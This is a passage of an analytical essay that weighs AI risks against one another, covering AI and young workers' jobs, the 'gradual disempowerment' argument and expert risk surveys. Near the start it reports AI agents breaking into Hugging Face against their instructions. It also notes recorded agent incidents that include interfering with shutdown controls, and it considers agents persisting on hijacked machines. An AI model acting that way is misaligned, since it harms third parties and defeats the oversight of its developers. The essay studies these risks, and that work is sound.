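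Amodei's critics now include people who want him to go further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. They agree that capability is growing faster than control but disagree about how long control would take to catch up.

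### Harm so far and harm to come

No one has reported much lasting damage from the attack. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said in November that the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Neither company seems to have published a total cost, which would have to include the investigations and the delayed training.

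Generated content has done far more harm. The fake video call at Arup cost US$25 million, the FBI recorded about $893 million of losses in complaints involving AI in 2025, and Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women within days. If risks were ranked only by past harm, autonomy would come well below generated content.

Incident counts support the same conclusion. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, according to ITWeb, has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, or roughly six or seven a year. They include deleted files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. The count may be incomplete because many failures happen inside companies, which may not report them. OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, more than the whole database contains. The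 number of agents in use has also grown greatly since 2022, so even a steep rise in incidents would not show that each agent had become more dangerous.

People who rank autonomy first are therefore relying on the trend and on how large the harm could become. If Amodei's botnet would cost $300 billion, a 0.3% chance of it each year would give about the same expected loss as the FBI's figure for 2025. A 3% chance would put the botnet far above the frauds, and a 0.03% chance would put it well below them.

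Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI near zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) points out that this is a personal estimate and that a rate can't be calculated from one incident like the attack. A botnet could do enormous damage without threatening human existence, so someone could agree with Delangue and still take Amodei's scenario seriously.

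The attack does remove one reason for thinking the chance negligible. It showed that agents, at least without their usual safeguards, can break into an unrelated company without a person telling them to, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted before July. There is still reason to doubt that they could keep running once their developer found out. If agents did keep running on hijacked machines after a company had shut down its test, that single case would be a much better reason to rank autonomy first than another 30 entries in the database.

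## Young workers' jobs and the case for gradual disruption

A decline in hiring leaves no record like that of the attack on Hugging Face, which began on a known date and reached a known number of servers. Nobody can name the trainees firms would have hired without AI, and even a firm may not know whether it would have hired one. Economists therefore estimate the loss by comparing jobs that AI could change with jobs that it could not. Much of their disagreement is about how else those jobs differ.

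Most of this research focuses on people at the start of their careers, because firms often give beginners the routine, easily checked work that language models do well. Some researchers see the loss of entry-level jobs as an early stage of a much larger process in which people gradually lose influence over the institutions they live under.

### The 19% gap

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Their August 2026 update follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, using ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models.

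Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had grown at the same rate as in the others, there would have been about 110 young workers in them in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. There were about 89, or 19% fewer.

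The 19% gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs lost or left them less often than before. Nearly half the gap comes from growth in the comparison group, and total employment at that age fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% is not the share of young people who lost a job.

The figures for older workers are a good reason to take the gap seriously. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same two groups grew by about 10%, whereas a slump in the exposed occupations should have hurt them too. Among the young, the decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Leaving out technology firms or adjusting for interest rates makes little difference.

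Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates. When the researchers adjust for education, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 and is only weakly significant. The adjustment may remove a false signal, such as the effect of disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but it could also remove part of the real effect, because AI is best at the kind of written-down knowledge that degrees teach.

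The exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic and were already declining relative to other jobs before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022 they had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position. If the decline were only a return to normal, it should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

The figure may not describe the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree most about education, health and public administration. ADP's payroll sample leans towards larger firms, so some young people those firms didn't hire may have found similar work at small ones. Brynjolfsson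 and colleagues acknowledge these problems, call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that economists have blamed AI too soon. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Across 683 occupations, the rankings for AI exposure and for suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77. Remote work could also discourage employers from hiring beginners, who may learn more slowly and need more supervision when their colleagues work elsewhere.

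Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires, mostly taken from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job adverts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They first tested the two explanations, AI and remote work, separately. For each, moving from a job with low exposure to one with high exposure predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. For remote work, that gap in exposure is roughly the one between a construction carpenter and a financial analyst. When they put both explanations in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

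They also found that, among firms with similar mixes of occupations, those that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors. Other evidence fits this. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in jobs exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

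But the two explanations were not tested on quite equal terms. Lambert and Schindler measured remote work by what employers actually offered, and AI by what a language model judged to be possible. The two measures are closely related, so if the AI measure is less accurate, some of AI's effect will tend to show up as an effect of remote work. They simulated this problem and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. Those simulations covered random errors, though, and a rating of what AI could do may differ systematically from where firms use it. Data on actual AI use would help, but none were available on the same scale.

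When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the same measure of remote work to their payroll analysis, the gap fell only from 18 points to 15. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The dispute is therefore partly about data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records from mostly larger US firms and identify juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use online profiles from four countries and identify juniors by job title and work history. Lambert and Schindler's figures also stop in 2025, and the payroll gap kept widening after that. They do not rule out strong effects of AI on jobs.

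Both explanations could apply to the same job. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming suggests that the pandemic broke junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine can read. For example, an insurer that started sending its junior analysts written instructions in 2021 could have sent the same instructions to a chatbot in 2025. In that case, it makes little sense to divide the lost jobs between the two causes. The distinction still matters for policy, because better management could make remote work easier for beginners but would not make them cheaper than software.

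### Why unemployment may not rise

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to measure unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They thought this might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to appear. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not in the official figures added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

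This is strong evidence against the mass graduate unemployment that some business leaders had predicted for that summer. It is weaker evidence against the 19% gap, because a graduate who hoped to become an analyst and now works in a café counts as employed. The two findings can both be true because, in the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the shortfall of young workers in exposed ones.

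Fairlie and Wu's comparison with young workers without a degree may also hide an effect. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses the same survey, finds that the decline falls on these workers, many of whom do office and administrative work. If AI hurts them as well as young graduates, both groups could do worse without the gap between them changing. The comparison with older graduates avoids this problem, and it also showed no significant rise.

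### Newer figures from Europe

European researchers published four sets of figures on AI and entry-level jobs in 2026. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports three of them. The fourth comes from HEC Paris and the Banque de France, and Bertheau (2026), one of its five authors, discusses it in *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?*.

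| Source | Measure | Young workers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ifo Institute, Germany | Employment in highly exposed jobs since late 2022 | −14% (full-time, ages 20–24) | +1.8% (all ages) |
| HEC Paris and Banque de France | Permanent hires since ChatGPT, ages 21–29 | −28.3% in the most exposed jobs | −7.5% in the least exposed jobs |
| European Commission | Employment in exposed sectors, 2022–2025 | +2.4% (ages 20–29) | +6.2% (ages 30–54) |
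| Eurofound, an EU agency | Hiring rate in all jobs, 2022–2025 | 17.9% to 15.9% (ages 15–29) | 10.2% to 8.9% (ages 30–49) |

The German result resembles the American one. The number of young workers fell 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000, which is comparable to the 11% fall in the payroll data, not the 19% gap. The much steeper French fall is in new hires, who are only a small part of the workforce in any year, so it would take years to reduce total employment by the same proportion.

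Eurofound disagrees with the other three. Hiring slowed by about 11% among the young and 13% among people aged 30 to 49, and the slowdown in jobs where people use AI heavily was similar for both groups. The share of young recruits entering such jobs rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025. Eurofound has the advantage of classifying occupations by actual AI use, but its young group includes everyone up to 29. In the American data, the gap is much smaller for people aged 26 to 30 than for those aged 22 to 25, so combining these ages could easily hide it.

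Across this research, effects tend to be larger in narrower groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies in Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on overall employment. It also cites a study of one freelance website, where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. A diffuse harm may well produce this pattern, because national averages dilute it. But some small group will always be doing badly for unrelated reasons, and researchers who examine enough groups will find one. The similar results for young workers in Germany, France and the United States make coincidence unlikely, though remote work spread in all three and could also explain them.

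### From lost jobs to lost influence

Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, the harm so far would be modest compared with that of a pandemic. People who put social disruption first are often more worried about where it could lead. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues set out the most developed version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They describe how people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling or any single disaster. Their argument has roughly five steps:

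1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in more and more of these roles, and competition pushes each firm and government to use it.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to respond to them.
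4. Losses in one area speed up losses in others. A company that earns its money with few workers can spend more on lobbying, and a government that lives on taxes from such companies will listen to them first.
5. In the end people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

Nobody has to intend this outcome. A manager who gives a trainee's work to software is making an ordinary decision about costs, and a manager who refuses may lose business to one who doesn't. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every system could do exactly what its owner asked, unlike in the attack on Hugging Face, where agents broke their instructions.

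Gradually replacing workers with AI could also concentrate power. Suppose a government wants to stop benefit payments to districts that voted against it. Today it would need hundreds of caseworkers to carry out the order, and some would refuse or call a journalist. If software processed the claims, a minister and a few administrators might be enough. The government could reach that point without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who retire. The American payroll data show firms reducing junior jobs in much the same way, by hiring less.

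In this example power moves from many people to a few. Kulveit and colleagues think the few could then lose it too, because a minister or chief executive who insists on understanding every decision will fall behind rivals who let AI decide. A shortage of juniors would make this worse. Lambert and Schindler warn that a lasting fall in early-career hiring, whatever its cause, leaves fewer experienced workers later. A ministry that hired no trainees for 20 years might have nobody left who knew its systems well enough to overrule them.

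The evidence on jobs supports only the beginning of the second step. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement, and experienced workers in exposed jobs were doing well. But this step could still come true if AI keeps improving. The third step is the weakest, because people whom the economy does not need can still have plenty of influence. Pensioners do little paid work, for example, yet politicians in rich democracies are usually afraid to cut their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil-funded states that can neglect their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. Norway, however, grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the money arrived.

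The pensioners' example is less reassuring than it looks. Their votes count because officials, judges and soldiers respect the result of an election, and a government that ignored it would face strikes and resignations. No society has yet had almost everyone in the pensioners' position while machines did the work of the officials and soldiers. But people would have time to protect themselves while they still had influence, and a lot of time if AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They could pass new laws, for instance, or give every citizen a share in the companies that own the systems.

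### One catastrophe or many small ones

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers terms for this dispute in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In a decisive catastrophe, one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable system, destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms interact and weaken a society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Her example combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violated rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a catastrophe of the accumulative kind, but one that needs no trigger or visible collapse, since people could lose their last real say in the economy even while it is booming.

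Suppose years of convincing fakes have left a country's voters unable to agree on basic facts. Many of its young people have never had a secure job and don't trust the government, and two companies run most of the software its hospitals and banks use. Then a cyberattack shuts down one of the companies, and the country descends into conflict over who did it and what to do. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack within a month, but an analyst who ranked AI risks one by one would probably blame the cyberattack.

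On this view, content harms, lost jobs and concentrated power all contribute to one outcome, and ranking them separately underrates all of them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a society collapses only if agreement about facts, broad employment and limits on power all fail. If each has an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance of collapse is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the failures instead happen in sequence, and each raises the chance of the next to 50%, the chance of collapse is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, about six times as high. Someone who rated the three failures separately would find none of them catastrophic and would not calculate the chance of collapse in either case.

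Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative view can reconcile people who worry about existential risk with people who worry about present harms. The two camps in the quarrel over the 2023 letters would then be studying different stages of the same process. But if fakes, unemployment, surveillance and monopolies all lead to the same catastrophe, then all of them are urgent, and the view doesn't help a regulator with 50 staff decide what to work on first. The view is also hard to refute, because almost any bad news about AI seems to confirm it.

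The best reply is that the theory changes what a regulator should look for. In the invented example, halving the chance of any one failure halves the chance of collapse, so the regulator should start with whichever failure is cheapest to prevent and does not have to decide which of the three is worst. Measures that make several failures less likely are better still. For example, requiring a named official to approve certain government decisions would limit concentrated power and keep some experienced people in their jobs.

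This reply holds only if collapse requires all the failures together. If any one of them were enough, the regulator would do better to start with the most likely one, which would mean ranking them after all. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, or how strongly one harm contributes to the next.

Kulveit and colleagues call for measures of how much influence people keep as AI spreads, and the share of national income that goes to wages is an obvious candidate. If AI took over a large part of office work and that share held steady, the economic part of their argument would be in doubt. If the share fell, researchers could directly test the weakest step in the argument by checking whether governments became less responsive to voters in the places where it fell most.

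## What experts say when asked to rank AI risks

Several of the largest AI risks have left no record of losses, votes or wages to examine, so researchers ask experts to rank them. Two large surveys published in 2026 produced seemingly contradictory results, but much of the difference is because they asked different people different questions. In one, from MIT and the University of Queensland, dangerous capabilities came first and false information fifth. In the other, from University College London (UCL), disinformation came first on a list of harms, and about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry.

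### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues surveyed their 272 experts on the 24 risks in the MIT catalogue in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated the risks they knew about, and between rounds they could revise their ratings after seeing the panel's anonymous answers and comments. This lets experts correct their mistakes if they misread a definition, and disagree with prominent experts without having to do so in person. Disagreement that remains after the third round is therefore more likely to be real. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

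Experts spread their 100 points across five levels of harm. The thresholds for two of the ten areas of harm show how steeply these levels rise.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | none, or minor injuries | under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
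| 4. Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

A risk's mean severity is its average level, so a score of 3.5 lies halfway between "substantial" and "severe". Its chance of catastrophe is the average number of points experts gave the top level. The results below are for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI.

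| Risk | Experts who knew the field | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between companies or states) | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

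The five risks are nearly tied on mean severity. If experts had moved 5 of their 100 points for false information up one severity level, its mean would have matched that of dangerous capabilities.

The experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ more between risks. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and false information are 8.7 points apart. If the two groups of raters were independent, that gap would have a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 15 points, so it probably reflects a real difference in what these experts believe, even though the intervals for the two estimates overlap slightly, between 16.9% and 18.1%. The gap of 5.2 points between power centralisation and false information could easily be due to chance.

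False information has almost the same mean as dangerous capabilities, despite its lower chance of catastrophe, because experts expected slightly more harm from it when no catastrophe occurs. Excluding the points for catastrophe, the average is about 3.2 for false information and 3.1 for dangerous capabilities. The earlier invented example of steady small frauds and a rare attack on a payment system has a similar contrast. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe would also move other risks above false information. AI that pursues its own goals did not make the top five by mean severity, but experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe.

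All these percentages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. They cite forecasting tournaments whose estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those forecasters were judging the chance of at least 800 million deaths rather than 1 million. Equal exaggeration of every risk wouldn't change the ranking, but specialists in pathogens or runaway AI may exaggerate more than specialists in chatbot errors because they have fewer past cases to check their estimates against.

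The chances for separate risks also can't be combined into a chance that at least one catastrophe happens. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of at least 10%, but one disaster could count under several risks, and nobody asked the experts for the combined probability.

### What modest safeguards would change

Experts also rated the risks on the assumption that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. Mean severity then fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 of a level. The chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics.

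Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). False information fell below 10%. Social disruption therefore looks relatively worse, and false information less threatening, once somebody tries to reduce the risks. One expert said this was because the companies building AI are also the best placed to profit from it, which technical fixes alone can't easily change.

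This is the closest the study comes to measuring tractability, but it is only a rough measure. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have fallen further than others because they are easier to reduce, because work on them has already started, or because they started higher. They also left the safeguards vague, so one expert may have imagined a new treaty and another a few more safety tests. The figure for environmental harm comes from only 34 experts, the smallest group for any risk.

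### Three worries per expert

Another weakness of the severity ratings is that a different group of people rated each risk. Someone who has spent years studying cyberattacks or false information may take that risk more seriously than an outsider would. The ranking therefore partly compares how worried different specialists are about their own subjects.

A separate question avoided this problem because every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance. With a panel of this size,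 sampling error alone could move each figure by five or six points, so the order of these five risks is not reliable either.

Two of the five are content harms, and a different content harm made the top five by severity. The catalogue defines "false information" as falsehoods that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine. "Disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns, surveillance and censorship. "Loss of consensus reality" happens when people see only what matches their existing beliefs, until a society no longer agrees on basic facts.

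The experts did not always keep to these definitions. One justified a high rating for false information by pointing to the cost of scams, which the catalogue lists elsewhere, and to a viral post that might set off trade tariffs. Another thought the harm was limited because people already get plenty of misinformation from mainstream sources such as television news. Simon, Altay and Mercier made a similar argument about elections.

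Some ratings also depended on doubtful figures. An expert who rated fraud wrote that AI scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would reach the catastrophic level within five years. The FBI's figure for 2025 is much lower, at about $893 million, though it covers only losses reported to one American agency. A panel that believed the higher figure would rank fraud well above where a panel that believed the lower figure would.

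An expert could choose both content risks, so the 22.1% who chose the first and the 21.6% who chose the second may include some of the same people. The share who chose at least one is between 22.1%, if everyone who chose the second also chose the first, and 43.7%, if nobody chose both. Likewise, the share who chose weapons and cyberattacks or dangerous capabilities is between 26.8% and 48.4%. Because these ranges overlap, the published percentages can't show which pair worried more experts.

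### The same researchers, asked twice

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the UCL team's survey of a broader group. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI to a large online archive since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of those invited. The published response rate of 7.6% includes people who started the survey but didn't finish it. The respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team published its first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. The data were about 20 months old when the 2026 paper appeared.

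One question listed possible negative effects of AI on people's lives and let respondents choose as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% chose misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, 59% cybercrime and 47% less social interaction. The list came from a survey of the British public, whose top three harms were the same.

Respondents answered another question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words. Misinformation appeared in 8.8% of the 3,718 answers, behind malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%) and followed by jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems follow human values and instructions, appeared in 4.0%, and existential risk in about 3%.

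These two results show the effect of question form unusually well, because the same people answered both questions in the same survey. Misinformation fell from 77% on the list to 8.8% in the text box and lost first place, although respondents' opinions had not changed. Part of the fall occurred because respondents could tick several items on the list but had to name one thing in the box. The list also reminded them of harms they might not otherwise have thought of, while the box let them name a worry that the list could have left out.

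Researchers put misinformation first in the list but not in the box. The list is the better guide to which harms they widely recognise, and the box to which ones are on their minds. Neither measures how severe or likely they think a harm is.

O'Donovan and colleagues think public debate and AI safety research give too much prominence to distant, speculative dangers, and they present the 3% for existential risk as a corrective. The figure is good evidence that most AI researchers don't regularly worry about extinction. But it doesn't show that the other 97% think extinction is unlikely. A researcher could believe there is a 5% chance of it and still write "fake news" because she had seen some that morning. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, adds that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

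### What happens when answers are grouped differently

Karanam and her colleagues read the free-text answers and gave each one up to three codes from a list of 51. Because an answer could have more than one code, the percentages for all the codes add up to about 137%. Like the Delphi figures, they can't be added together to get a share of researchers. The percentages for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, for example, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that slightly less than 25% of answers had at least one of these four codes.

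The counts for individual codes can still give a range for the number of answers in a larger group of codes. The minimum is the count for the group's most common code, and the maximum is the sum of the counts for all its codes. The groups below are an interpretation, and O'Donovan and colleagues did not use them.

| Group | Codes included | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Content harm | misinformation, manipulation, slop, fraud, telling AI from humans | 8.8–13.4% |
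| Losing control of advanced AI | alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment | 4.0–12.0% |
| Social disruption | jobs, general societal impacts, power concentration, inequality | 7.1–20.0% |

The ranges for these risks overlap, so almost any order is possible. Existential risk looks far smaller than misinformation when each is counted under a single code, but much of that gap could disappear when related worries are counted together. Grouping them might also put social disruption first, although it never ranked first under a single code.

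The two most common codes, malicious use and misuse, belong in none of these groups. Karanam notes that few of the people who wrote about misuse described what they had in mind. An answer such as "bad actors" could come from someone thinking about deepfakes or nerve gas. Together, the two codes cover between 10.6% and 20.5% of answers, so more specific answers could have decided the order of the groups.

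The MIT categories overlap in a similar way. Their definition of "dangerous capabilities" includes deception, persuasion and manipulation, as well as hacking and weapons development. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, study co-author Peter Slattery gives the creation of deepfakes as another example. An expert who fears a chatbot that can talk people into anything could therefore vote for dangerous capabilities and seem to rank content harm lower. The MIT panel ranked dangerous capabilities highest, so its top risk includes persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025.

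Content harm therefore loses votes to a competing heading, in addition to being split among several of its own. Capability is also split, with one heading for dangerous capabilities and another for weapons and cyberattacks, so different headings would not necessarily put content first. But citing the study as proof that experts rank capability above content relies on a distinction the catalogue doesn't make clearly.

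### Asking for probabilities

AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, surveys researchers for their forecasts. Its best-known survey, published in January 2024, had 2,778 respondents who had presented or published work at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the organisation's co-founder, says that they estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. They also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which is critical of the survey, says that headlines reduced the results to one number, a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

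DailyAI reports that more than 70% of the same respondents also expressed significant concern about nearer harms such as deepfakes, the manipulation of public opinion, engineered weapons, authoritarian control and growing inequality. As in the UCL list, people who could express concern about several harms did so. The 5% figure gives little information about how they would have ranked those harms against extinction.

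O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if knowing how to build AI gave them special knowledge of its future. They also argue that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and that asking about extinction leaves respondents no room to describe the risk in another way. They note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, which may affect what it asks. They refer readers to Katja Grace of AI Impacts for a response on the methods of both surveys.

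Forecasting questions can be useful even if researchers are not good forecasters. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster needs some estimate of its probability, however rough. A forecasting survey can also show how much researchers disagree if it publishes the full distribution of answers and not just the median. Asking researchers to name one worry can hide that disagreement, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at zero may both answer "jobs".

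The objection that survey results depend on wording is harder to answer. In an older survey of language technology researchers, 36% agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of all-out nuclear war this century. IFLScience reports that some who disagreed said they would have accepted less extreme wording. In the same survey, 87% expected their field to have a positive effect overall. The gap between the 36% and the UCL figure of 3% may reflect different questions as well as different professions, since the older survey asked whether a disaster was possible and the UCL survey asked for the single greatest worry.

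### AI among the world's other risks

Some surveys rank AI against dangers such as war and extreme weather. In 2024 the World Economic Forum put misinformation and disinformation first among short-term risks. For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the Forum asked more than 1,300 experts about risks in the current year, the years to 2028, and the decade to 2036. Misinformation was still a top short-term concern, but the adverse outcomes of AI rose further in rank between the short and the long term than any of the other 32 risks.

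That rise shows how much the time horizon matters, because the same experts used the same list of risks for each period. Someone preparing for the next election will get a different answer from these experts than someone planning for the 2030s. The Delphi study's five-year horizon falls between the two, and the UCL question about one worry set no horizon, so each respondent supplied their own.

In the French insurer AXA's 2026 report, AI and big data rose from fourth to first place among experts, ahead of climate change, and from seventh to second among the public. According to L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026), 4,345 experts and 24,000 members of the public each ranked five risks out of 20 by their possible impact over the next five to ten years.

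Infobae (2026) reports that, among respondents who chose AI, 34% of experts and 34% of the public were most concerned about human rights, bias and the misuse of data. Jobs came second, with 28% of those experts and 30% of the public, followed by decisions that nobody can explain. Cyber risks, a separate item on the list, came fourth among experts. These reasons suggest that the result is not good evidence of growing fear of runaway AI.

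The rise is also less clear than the headline suggests. AXA employs 89% of the experts on its panel, so the ranking mainly reflects what insurance staff think. AXA also changed the panel and the list of risks in 2026, and L'ADN advises caution in comparing the ranks with earlier ones. AXA (2023) reported that AI jumped from 14th to fourth among its experts in 2023, and Atlas Magazine (2025) reported that it stayed fourth in 2024 and 2025. A sudden rise after years in the same place could reflect a change in mood, different panel members or different wording.

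AI rose from tenth to second place in the 2026 ranking of business risks by Allianz, a German insurer. But Allianz (2026) groups risks differently, counting misinformation and disinformation as part of AI, along with legal liability and problems in putting AI to use.

| Survey | Where AI-generated falsehoods count |
|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Under several separate risks, with persuasion also under dangerous capabilities |
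| O’Donovan and colleagues, list | One item, misinformation and fake news |
| World Economic Forum | Under misinformation and disinformation, separate from the adverse outcomes of AI |
| Allianz | Inside AI |

If a wave of convincing fakes alarmed every expert equally, misinformation would rise in the World Economic Forum's ranking and AI would rise in Allianz's. In the MIT catalogue, the extra votes might be spread across so many risks that none moved much. The three rankings would then show different trends, even though the experts had all reacted the same way.

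### Who answered, and when

The surveys also define experts differently. Members of the MIT panel needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Many had therefore made AI risk their career, which may make them both better informed about it and more inclined to think it is large. Only 4% worked for frontier AI companies. The UCL respondents mostly build, study or apply AI, and 87% thought its benefits at least matched its risks.

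Answers within the UCL group also varied with beliefs about the future of AI. Of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at least as well as people at most tasks) was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The sceptics were more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). A panel with more women or fewer believers would have produced a different list, even if asked the same question.

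The dates may explain some of the remaining difference. The UCL team collected its answers in mid-2024, when many countries were holding elections and newspapers were full of warnings about deepfakes. By the time the Delphi study started in September 2025, those elections had passed without the predicted flood of deepfakes, and models had become much better at writing software. Nobody asked the same people both times, so we can't tell how much the change in date contributed.

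Both studies also came before the agent incidents of 2026. Even AXA's experts had finished answering on 24 June, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the Delphi study, one participant said AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. Another saw little evidence of such goals in current systems and blamed any harm on the human values built into them. The attack might not have changed their minds, since people still disagree about what the agents' behaviour meant, but they would have had a real case to discuss.

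A new survey might well rank autonomy higher, but the rise would be hard to interpret, because a dramatic event can teach experts something about a danger or just make it easier to recall. Saeri and colleagues propose tracking expert opinion as AI improves. If they asked the same panel the same questions again and the ratings rose only for AI that pursues its own goals and for groups of interacting agents, the attack would be a likely cause. If the ratings rose for all 24 risks, including toxic content and environmental harm, the experts would probably just be more worried about AI in general.

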